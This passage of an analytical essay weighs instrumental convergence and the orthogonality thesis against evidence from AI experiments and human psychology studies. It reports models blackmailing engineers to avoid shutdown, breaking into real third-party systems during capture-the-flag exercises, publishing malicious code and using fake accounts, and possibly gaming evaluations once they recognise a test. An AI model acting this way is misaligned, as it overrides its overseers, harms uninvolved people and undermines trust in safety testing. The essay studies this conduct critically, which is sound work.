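Bostrom's usual examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating pi, for which more resources would always help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Even for an open-ended goal, trying to acquire an extreme amount of resources is harder than trying to acquire a moderate amount and can fail in worse ways.

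The argument is convincing against the claim that nearly every possible goal gives an agent a reason to seize everything, but weaker against Bostrom's claims about an agent with no rivals and mature technology. Such an agent could launch one spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds, and the copies could gather resources from much of the observable universe. Gathering extreme amounts of resources would then take little more effort than gathering moderate amounts. Bostrom adds that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to plan better and build defences.

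### Goals that an agent can finish

If nearly all the danger comes from open-ended goals, a natural remedy is to give AI goals it can complete. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving itself first would delay the milk, so the agent has good reason to do neither.

Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. If it maximises the probability of success, it might never stop using resources to check. Each check raises that probability by less than the one before, but any gain is better than none if the agent wants nothing else.

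This happens only if the agent has no competing reason to stop. Bostrom's example assumes that the agent loses nothing it values by checking again. If it also wanted to save electricity, even slightly, it would stop when another check was no longer worth the power. If its goal were to be 99 percent sure of having 32 paperclips, it would stop once it judged that it was that sure. Limited goals therefore make agents safer, as long as they limit the agent's effort as well as what it produces. Such goals are less attractive to a company that wants an agent to keep increasing its profits.

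### The cost of conflict

An agent that wants more resources might still avoid fighting people for them. Philosophers disagree about whether very powerful AI would enter a destructive conflict with humanity. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have not shown that it would. They reply that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals, and that instrumental convergence suggests these systems will seek power and self-preservation.

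Conflicting goals don't always lead to a fight. Suppose an AI could have 60 percent of the disputed resources through a peaceful agreement. A war would destroy 20 percent of them, and the winner would take the remaining 80 percent. The AI would gain from war only if its chance of winning were above 75 percent, because 0.75 × 80 = 60. If people offered it 80 percent, it would gain nothing from war, even if victory were certain.

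These figures would change as the AI became more powerful. If its victory were certain and a war destroyed only 1 percent of the resources, people would have to offer it 99 percent to make peace equally attractive. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that instrumental convergence may predict little, because we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give it without knowing its final goals. But it also concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

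An AI's peaceful conduct while it is weak is poor evidence of how it would act later. Bostrom's pi agent might work well with people for years because cooperation produces the most decimals of pi. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its final goal would be the same.

### How indifference could kill

Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's warning that an AI could be indifferent to people and still use their atoms for something else. An AI could also kill people by using what they depend on. A pi agent might cover farmland with solar panels and divert rivers to cool its computers. People would starve, even though their deaths did not serve its goal.

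The agent might also have a reason to act against people directly, because they could switch it off, change its goal or build a competing superintelligence. Bostrom expects such an agent to eliminate threats if it can. It would do so without malice, since it would leave people alone if they could neither threaten it nor supply anything it could use.

Instrumental convergence alone does not establish that any of this would happen. The argument needs several further premises:

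1. The agent's goal is open-ended enough that it keeps finding uses for more resources.
2. It has enough power to take what people need, and to overcome their resistance at an acceptable cost.
3. It expects to gain more by taking those things than by trading, sharing or looking elsewhere.
4. Nothing else that it wants, and no rule it follows, restrains it strongly enough.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* focuses on the last premise. Anyone who predicts catastrophe must show that AI systems will care so little about the consequences that they would completely disempower humanity to gain power. This is a fair demand, because caring slightly about people is very different from not caring at all.

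Suppose an agent can use resources across many galaxies, and sparing the Earth would reduce what it could achieve by a billionth. If it values human survival at a millionth of what it could achieve, it will spare the Earth, because survival is worth a thousand times what it gives up. If it places no value on human survival, it will use the Earth for any gain, however small.

A weak concern for people would protect them much less while the agent was still confined to one planet. If sparing farmland and rivers then reduced what the agent could achieve by a tenth, a weight of one millionth on people's welfare would be far too small to make it spare them. The agent might also keep people alive but give them no say in their future.

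An agent could be restrained by something other than concern for people. If its training had made it unwilling to break the law, it could refuse to take farmland without caring about the people who eat the crops. Carlsmith favours restraints of this kind, though a more capable agent would find more ways around them.

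## Do more capable AI systems behave better or worse?

AI systems are now capable enough for researchers to test some of these arguments on them. To do this, researchers have to measure capability, moral judgement and conduct separately.

Capability is what a system can do. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that agents can now recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take a person weeks. Moral judgement is how a system answers questions about right and wrong. Conduct is what it does during a task in which it could harm someone. METR rates incidents by deceptiveness and by overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted. An agent that openly deletes files the user told it to leave alone has overreached without deceiving anyone.

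People are often capable without having good judgement, or judge well and still behave badly. A rally driver, for example, may know the speed limit and still break it on the way home.

### Larger models answer moral questions more like people

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a driverless car should spare when a collision is unavoidable. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put the same kind of question to 75 versions of language models with between 270 million and a trillion weights. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, social status and number, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

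For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed a model's choices. If making a character young instead of old raises the chance that the model spares them from 30 to 70 percent, for example, the model's score for age is 0.4. Nine scores *m*<sub>i</sub> describe the model and nine scores *h*<sub>i</sub> describe people on average. The distance between them is

D = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> (*m*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>i</sub>)²).

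Larger models were closer to people. The distance, D, shrank with the number of weights, S, roughly as D ∝ S<sup>−0.10</sup>. A model ten times as large was therefore about 21 percent closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, particularly small models.

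Takemoto accounted for differences between model families, so the result doesn't simply reflect one developer making models that are both larger and better. Release date made no difference after accounting for size, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a difference to appear. Takemoto also preferred versions that developers had trained as assistants, so the study can't show what effect size would have without that training.

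A model can match people's judgments and still be wrong. If people tend to spare those of high status over those of low status, a model scores better by doing the same. A simple explanation for the trend is that larger models are better at predicting what people write, including about right and wrong. The result therefore supports the claim that more capable systems learn more about human morality, but it doesn't show that they act on it, since Dung's imaginary superintelligence that wants only paperclips would also do very well on this test.

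### Preferences that fit together

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues examined whether the choices a model says it would make are consistent with one another. Suppose a model prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo, and Oslo to Rome. Those preferences are inconsistent because no set of scores could describe them. If the model preferred Rome to Oslo instead, a utility function could describe its preferences by giving Rome the highest score and Oslo the lowest. In the study, more capable models had more consistent preferences.

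This is some evidence against Belrose and Pope's suspicion that trained networks have only a collection of habits and no real goals. But consistent preferences can be terrible, as in Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula. The evidence is also limited to stated preferences, which a model may not act on when it has work to do. Mazeika and colleagues warn that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it as it becomes more autonomous.

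### Consistent errors and random ones

An AI with a harmful goal would presumably fail in a consistent direction, because what we see as its mistakes would all serve that goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail this way or take nonsensical actions that serve no goal.

They ran models repeatedly on the same task and divided the error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. The incoherence of the errors is the share that comes from variance:

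incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send £100 to a charity, and it gets the amount wrong in one of three ways.

| What the assistant sends | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always £110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| £90 half the time and £110 the other half | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| £100 half the time and £120 the other half | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The assistant that always sends £110 might have a goal of its own, such as giving recipients extra money. The one that sends £90 as often as £110 is probably just unreliable.

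Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, on every task and with every leading model they measured. They also found that the effect of model size varied between experiments, and concluded that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate incoherence on its own.

These results are evidence against the idea that present systems fail mainly because they are skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. They are less informative about how dangerous the failures are. If a better model reduced the squared bias in the table's last row to 10 and the variance to 50, its incoherence would rise from 50 to 83 percent, even though both kinds of error had shrunk. Incoherent failures can also do great harm, just as a drunk driver can without wanting to hit anyone. The finding is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, since an agent can have consistent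 preferences and still carry out a long task erratically.

### Blackmail in fiction, break-ins in reality

In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how models behave in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models from across the industry sometimes took egregious actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this. A shorter summary of the same research, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning it never resorted to blackmail.

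Nobody was in danger in those tests, but models have since harmed real organisations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into other people's systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of data. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

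- **Claude Mythos 5** put a package of harmful code on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their software for the language Python. Fifteen outside computers installed it, all of which probably belonged to security companies that check new packages. One of them leaked its access credentials, and the model used these to enter the company's live database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account.
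- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into other organisations' accounts. It stopped when it realised its mistake. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5 or 6 percent of the time.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. Another configuration error prevented this, and after further attempts to find its target it broke into a third party's machine. It tried to give up eight times in all.

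Anthropic found two faults in the models' conduct. One was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

A more deceptive case occurred during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

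### Mistake or indifference?

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it worked on the PyPI upload. If it believed this, the harm looks like a mistake. Anthropic first took the model's statements at face value, but later experiments gave reason to doubt them.

Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 percent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on the upload, as many as 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might, but this fell close to zero later in the session.

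They then edited the record and reran the model from the moment before it committed to its plan. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it was real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without them. It stopped using its original route only when a message explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those reruns it searched for a simulated way to upload the package.

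Mythos 5 behaved like a builder who stops when someone points out an ants' nest but otherwise avoids looking at the ground. A builder who would destroy the nest only by mistake would move the foundations on seeing ants all over the plot, while an indifferent builder would carry on even after being shown the nest. Mythos 5's behaviour falls between pure ignorance and complete indifference, with no sign of malice. This is still dangerous, because there will not always be someone to point out the harm.

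Reminders also wore off quickly. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when a message telling it to touch only the systems named in its task came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the message came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue in the same way. The reruns may exaggerate how likely the model is to start misbehaving, since they began partway through a session in which it had already misbehaved.

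Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence about whether it had permission. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model usually acknowledged this already. In the unedited reruns, it accessed the company's system about 69 percent of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to about 23 percent, nearly all of it just reading pages or data, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero. The model's restraint seems to have come more from rules about permission than from concern for the company.

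### Training can change conduct without changing ability

The orthogonality thesis implies that an AI system's behavior could get better or worse while its capability stayed much the same. OpenAI caused such a change by accident in 2019 with a stray minus sign, and researchers have now done so on purpose many times.

The best-known change for the worse is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews the experiments. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave disturbing answers to unrelated open-ended questions, such as what they would do with power.

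Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. Neither group changed in this way. The code for the class was just as insecure, so the wider change must depend on what the code implies about whoever writes it. This fits the theory that training changes the character a model is playing. So does the behavior of the Claude model that cheated on coding tasks and then expressed a desire for world domination.

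Later researchers produced the same effect by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. One very small addition to a model's weights was enough to cause it. The altered models could still refuse openly harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards.

Bad traits therefore tend to appear together in these models. This is evidence against treating an AI's goals as if they were drawn at random, though it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. If traits were independent, knowing that a model had learned to write insecure code wouldn't help us predict its views on power.

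In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from training a model on a narrow harmful task varied from question to question. They could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity before that training. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better in general.

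Good conduct learned in one kind of situation can also carry over to others. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on examples of an AI advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a blog post about the research, reports that three million tokens of these examples improved conduct as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. In another comparison, training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3 percent.

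An AI can even design such training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each fault while largely preserving the model's general capability. These methods also worked on tests that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers with up to eight hours each did worse than the agents.

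These experiments are good evidence that ability doesn't determine behaviour in current AI systems. But the benefits of training may not extend to every situation a model will encounter. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, found that training on cases close to the test improved scores on that test but not in separate audits. Oddly, the effects of narrow training in bad behaviour can spread widely, while those of training in good behaviour often don't. One possible reason is that a single clear lapse reveals more about someone's character than good behaviour in a familiar test, which both a decent person and a careful fraud would pass.

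### Newer models are more capable and have had more safety training

The most capable models in Anthropic's comparison did not behave worst. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Opus 5 and the more capable Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30 percent of the time.

Researchers also had nine models take over at the points where the original models had made harmful decisions. Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed in about 75 to 85 percent of cases in each of the three incidents tested. Opus 5 always declined in the Mythos 5 incident but almost never did in the research model's incident, where the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85 percent of the time. So behavior doesn't consistently improve or worsen as models become more capable.

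Even a steady improvement in behavior would be hard to interpret. Newer AI models are more capable, but they have also had more training in how to behave, so comparing them with older models can't show which change made the difference. Similarly, if a car maker's new model is faster, has better brakes and is in fewer accidents, that doesn't show that speed prevents accidents.

Changing only the training is more informative. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training, and thinks this may explain some of the improvement in its latest models. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to give models of very different ability the same safety training. Takemoto's study comes closest, but it measures judgement rather than behaviour, and its large and small models may have been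 trained differently.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating in their output that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back in a real system, but Mythos 5 has also described real surroundings as simulated.

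Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies publish. Such gaming could explain the perfect scores on the blackmail test, although Kutasov and colleagues' results with dilemmas unlike the test make it less likely to be the whole explanation.

It is also getting harder to check why a model behaves as it does. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing tests of the model. It reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Good behavior doesn't prove that a model has good goals, and researchers are losing one of their ways to check whether it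 does.

### Better conduct and greater risk

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. Suppose one model attempts something catastrophic once in a million tasks and succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts. If its successor makes half as many attempts but succeeds in 10 percent of them, it will cause five times as many catastrophes over the same number of tasks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case partly on the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and partly on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

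Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted that estimate in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their good behaviour. They judged the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

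A safety judgement that depends on a model's limited capability becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, unless their behaviour improves fast enough to compensate. Anthropic's list of limitations notes that both capabilities and propensities could change suddenly as models grow. If that happened, tests on the previous model would be a poor guide to the next one.

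## Are more intelligent people kinder, and do we expect the same of machines?

People have far more experience with clever humans than with capable AI systems, for which researchers have only a few years of evidence. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post from his time at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses that experience to argue against the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, he argues, education would help people achieve their goals but never improve those goals. It would be good for people who share our values, and we should hope that everyone else stays ignorant.

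Aaronson rejects this conclusion. He grants that the world would be better off if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who helped spread nuclear weapons technology, had never learned to build such weapons. But he thinks education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their abilities. He credits it with widening their empathy and leading to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

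Aaronson therefore believes "at most" in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which an agent can be very intelligent without having good goals, but intelligence and goals are not fully independent. A brilliant paperclip maker is possible, just as some people with an IQ of 180 care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals that far. His view contradicts the claim that an agent's intelligence is unrelated to its likely goals, but it doesn't contradict Bostrom's thesis.

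A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* replies that knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and that most people already have some moral ones, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. Parents who learn that smoke harms babies may start smoking outside, although they cared about their baby all along. This reply is less convincing for slavery, since many slave owners knew they were causing suffering.

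Even if education changes people's final goals, it may not do so by making them more intelligent. Schools also teach values directly, through rules, stories and example. German schools in the 1930s, for instance, taught children to despise Jews. The history of education is good evidence that training can change goals, for better or worse, but weaker evidence that intelligence improves them.

### Scientists and the Nazis

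Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a "civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that the academics who supported the Nazis were mostly second-rate, the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan being among the few exceptions, and that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. Dung, who defends the orthogonality thesis, mentions the same pattern as apparent evidence against it, and adds that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler.

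There were more exceptions than Aaronson suggests. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, campaigned against "Jewish physics". Josef Mengele, who carried out experiments on prisoners at Auschwitz, had doctorates in anthropology and medicine. These cases show that a first-rate education or scientific ability does not guarantee decency, though it may still make decency more likely.

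The general pattern is also hard to interpret, because many of the scientists Aaronson lists on the Allied side were Jewish, and the Nazis began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933. These scientists did not need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that wanted to kill them. A fairer test would compare brilliant and ordinary people whom the Nazis did not persecute. Neither Aaronson nor Dung makes this comparison.

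### Intelligence and violent crime

Sweden has much better data. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by ...?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) studied 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. Each had taken an intelligence test for military service at about 18 and received a score from one to nine. Among those with a brother in the study, men convicted of violent crime averaged 3.8, compared with 5.2 for the others.

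Frisell and colleagues reported a coefficient of −0.19 for the link between men's intelligence scores and violent convictions. Roughly, if men with a certain score had a 5 percent chance of a violent conviction, men who scored two points higher would have about a 2 percent chance. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, Stewart-Williams discusses a study of about 20,000 Finns and also reports that people with lower IQs are more likely to offend.

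Accounting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the home town changed the Swedish coefficient only to −0.18. This suggests that the link doesn't arise mainly because poverty leads to both low scores and crime. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* cites an early meta-analysis, which combined the results of 35 studies of social class and crime and found an average effect of only −0.09.

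Families differ in many ways that a census doesn't record, so Frisell and colleagues also compared full brothers. The coefficient shrank to −0.10, which would lower the 5 percent chance to about 3 percent instead of 2. Errors in the test matter more in comparisons between brothers, so they explain some of the reduction, but probably not all of it. Family background therefore seems to account for part of the link, but not most of it.

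Schooling is harder to separate from intelligence. Children who score low on intelligence tests may struggle at school and turn to crime, or badly behaved children may miss lessons and score lower as a result. But low scores are already linked to serious behaviour problems before children start school, so neither explanation can be complete.

A review cited in *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* found a link between lower intelligence and offending in people's reports of their own offences as well as in official records. Clever criminals may be better at avoiding the police, but if that fully explained the link, it would not appear in the self-reports.

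The link between higher intelligence and fewer convictions for violence is probably real, but it may have little to do with kindness. Someone with good job prospects has more to lose by going to prison, and someone who argues well has less need for violence. Convictions for violence also leave out fraud and most other harm that requires careful planning, and intelligent people might do more of that kind of harm than average.

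### Cooperation that pays

Experiments can show more about why clever people behave well. For *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had 792 students play games for money. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 48 points each, and if both cheat, they get 25 each. If only one cheats, that player gets 50 and the other gets 12.

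The researchers put students with high and low scores on a reasoning test into separate groups, without telling them how they had been divided. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance that the same pair would play another. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 percent in the low-scoring ones.

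Much of the gap came from players in the low-scoring groups who cheated just after both partners had cooperated. They gained two points immediately but lost their partner's trust. Proto and colleagues compare this to people forgetting to apply a rule they know. In another game, where nobody could gain by breaking off successful cooperation, the two groups did equally well.

The high-scoring students don't seem to have been kinder. They were no more likely than the others to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, had only a temporary effect on cooperation.

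When the chance of another round was only 50 percent, both groups cooperated at similarly low rates, except in one unusual session. The table shows why shorter games make cooperation less attractive to someone who cares only about points. It gives a player's average total per game if the partner cooperates until someone cheats and then cheats in every later round.

| Chance of another round | Cooperate with a willing partner | Cheat a willing partner | Cooperate with a cheat, then cheat | Cheat a cheat |
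|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 192 | 125 | 87 | 100 |
| 50% | 96 | 75 | 37 | 50 |

In the longer games, cooperating gains 67 points if the partner is willing and loses 13 if the partner is a cheat, so it is worth trying if the chance that the partner is willing is above about 16 percent (13/80). In the shorter games, the gain is only 21 points, so the chance has to be above 38 percent (13/34).

So a selfish but clever player would have good reason to cooperate in the longer games and be more careful in the shorter ones. Selfishness could explain the results well enough that they aren't evidence of kindness, though they don't prove that the students were selfish.

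Clever players also cooperated less when they knew their partner was less clever. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested 430 people, 100 of whom played the prisoner's dilemma. Some could see their own test score and their partner's approximate score. When the partner's score was lower, this information reduced a player's odds of cooperating at the start by almost 80 percent, and the probability by about 12.5 percentage points. The effect was larger when the gap in scores was larger.

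The lower-scoring partners earned less as a result. Lambrecht and colleagues conclude that the higher scorers trusted these partners less, perhaps because they doubted that the partners understood the game. A machine that cooperated with people only because it benefited could have the same doubt about us.

### Callousness at every level of intelligence

Psychopathy is more directly relevant to goals, because its main traits include callousness and a lack of remorse. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) combined 105 correlations from studies with 27,094 participants. More intelligent people tended to be very slightly less psychopathic, although films often portray psychopaths as geniuses, like Hannibal Lecter. The correlation was −0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse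 one, so differences in intelligence account for about half a percent of the variation in psychopathy (0.07² ≈ 0.005).

The correlation was slightly stronger for antisocial personality disorder, at −0.13, but this diagnosis depends more on behaviour and less on personality. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people and a lack of firm moral standards). It did find a small negative correlation between intelligence and the part of psychopathy that covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

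A total score can hide opposite effects. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues cite earlier research that found people with better verbal skills scored higher on the charming, manipulative side of psychopathy and lower on the callous side. Still, the overall result roughly fits the compatibility claim, since people with little concern for others are found at every level of intelligence. It also weakens Railton's argument from psychopaths. Poor impulse control may make psychopaths worse planners, but a lack of remorse evidently doesn't prevent someone from doing well on an intelligence test.

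### Why machines might be different

Even if intelligence makes people behave better, it might not do the same for machines. Nearly all humans have social emotions such as sympathy and guilt, which evolved in a species that lives in groups. Intelligence can improve people's behaviour by helping them foresee when they would hurt someone they care about.

Suppose people can gain 10 points by doing something that might make a stranger lose 100, and that they care about a stranger's loss a fifth as much as their own. If they think the probability of harm is *q*, the expected harm counts for 0.2 × 100 × *q* = 20*q*. They will hold back if this is more than 10, so when *q* is above one half. When the act would hurt the stranger, people who predict better are more likely to realise this and hold back, so intelligence and good behaviour are correlated.

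An agent that doesn't care about strangers at all gives no weight to harming them, so it goes ahead however accurately it predicts the harm. We can't learn much about such an agent from studies of ordinary people, because nearly everyone in them has at least some concern for others.

Developers may be able to give machines something that works like concern. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, accept that more capable models tend to match people's moral judgements better, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training rather than to intelligence. This is plausible, but Takemoto's comparison of models can't separate the effect of safety training from that of intelligence.

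### Tom and OmegaAI

Myers and Everett tested whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. They ran nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants, mainly British, and registered their plans before collecting the data. In one study, participants read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence experts had supposedly rated as either "extremely high" or "very low". Participants rated the highly intelligent versions of both as more moral, and the stated level of intelligence accounted for roughly 11 percent of the variation in these ratings. Other participants read that Tom or OmegaAI had high or low morality instead, and rated the more moral versions as more intelligent.

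This doesn't show that participants thought intelligence itself improves morality. They might have assumed that a company good enough to build a brilliant AI would also take care to make it ethical. Myers and Everett therefore used an augmentation design, in which participants rated an unintelligent agent, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. The breakthrough was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. Nothing in the story changed their morals, but on a seven-point scale, Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

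In later studies, Myers and Everett told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve a goal, whatever that goal was. They also divided morality into competence and motivation, much as Dung separates understanding morality from caring about it. Moral competence meant knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Moral motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

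After the breakthrough, participants rated Tom's moral competence about 2.4 points higher and OmegaAI's about 2.5 points higher. This is a reasonable inference, since it takes intelligence to predict what people will condemn. But they also rated moral motivation higher, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. They had learned only that OmegaAI was better at achieving its goals, and many concluded that it would care more about other people.

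The experiments may exaggerate how firmly people believe this. Participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except how intelligent it was, and some questions asked what they expected "given" its high intelligence. They might rely on intelligence less when judging a real system they had used.

Participants didn't consistently think that a more intelligent AI would be safer. The table shows the results for perceived danger in the five main studies. The participant numbers include people who read about Tom.

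| Study | Participants | What people read or rated | Perceived danger from a more intelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | High or low intelligence | No significant change |
| 1b | 739 | An AI before and after a breakthrough | No reduction |
| 2a | 353 | High or low ability to achieve goals | No significant change |
| 2b | 362 | An AI before and after a breakthrough | Slightly lower, on weak evidence |
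| 3 | 365 | How much a breakthrough would change an AI | Higher |

In the last study, participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that people see a more intelligent machine as more able to do damage but less likely to want to. Consistent with this, participants who expected a larger improvement in moral motivation tended to expect less danger, while expected improvements in moral competence were not clearly related to expected danger.

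This helps explain why people find both popular intuitions about superintelligence convincing. When people hope that it would be too wise to harm anyone, they apply to machines an inference they also make about each other. The fear that it would turn on us could come from thinking about how much damage it could do, even without believing that intelligence brings malice, so one person can easily have both intuitions.

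Neither intuition is true just because people find it natural. Myers and Everett call the inference from intelligence to morality a "moral illusion", but they accept that public opinion doesn't determine whether the orthogonality thesis is true. They worry that people who see capable AI systems behaving well will credit the systems' intelligence and see less need for the safety training that produced the behavior.

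## Do humans behave like a disease?

The popular argument that AI would spread like a virus starts from the claim that humans already do. The best-known version of this claim is in the film *The Matrix* (1999), where a computer program called Agent Smith tells a human prisoner that "human beings are a disease, a cancer of this planet", according to a transcript on the blog The Teeming Brain.

### From Gaia to Agent Smith

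Physicians made the comparison long before the film. In 1955, Alan Gregg of the Rockefeller Foundation compared the growth of the world's population to the multiplication of cancer cells, as MacDougall recounts in *Humans as Cancer*. He thought slums resembled the dead tissue in a tumour, and hoped the comparison would encourage "human self-restraint".

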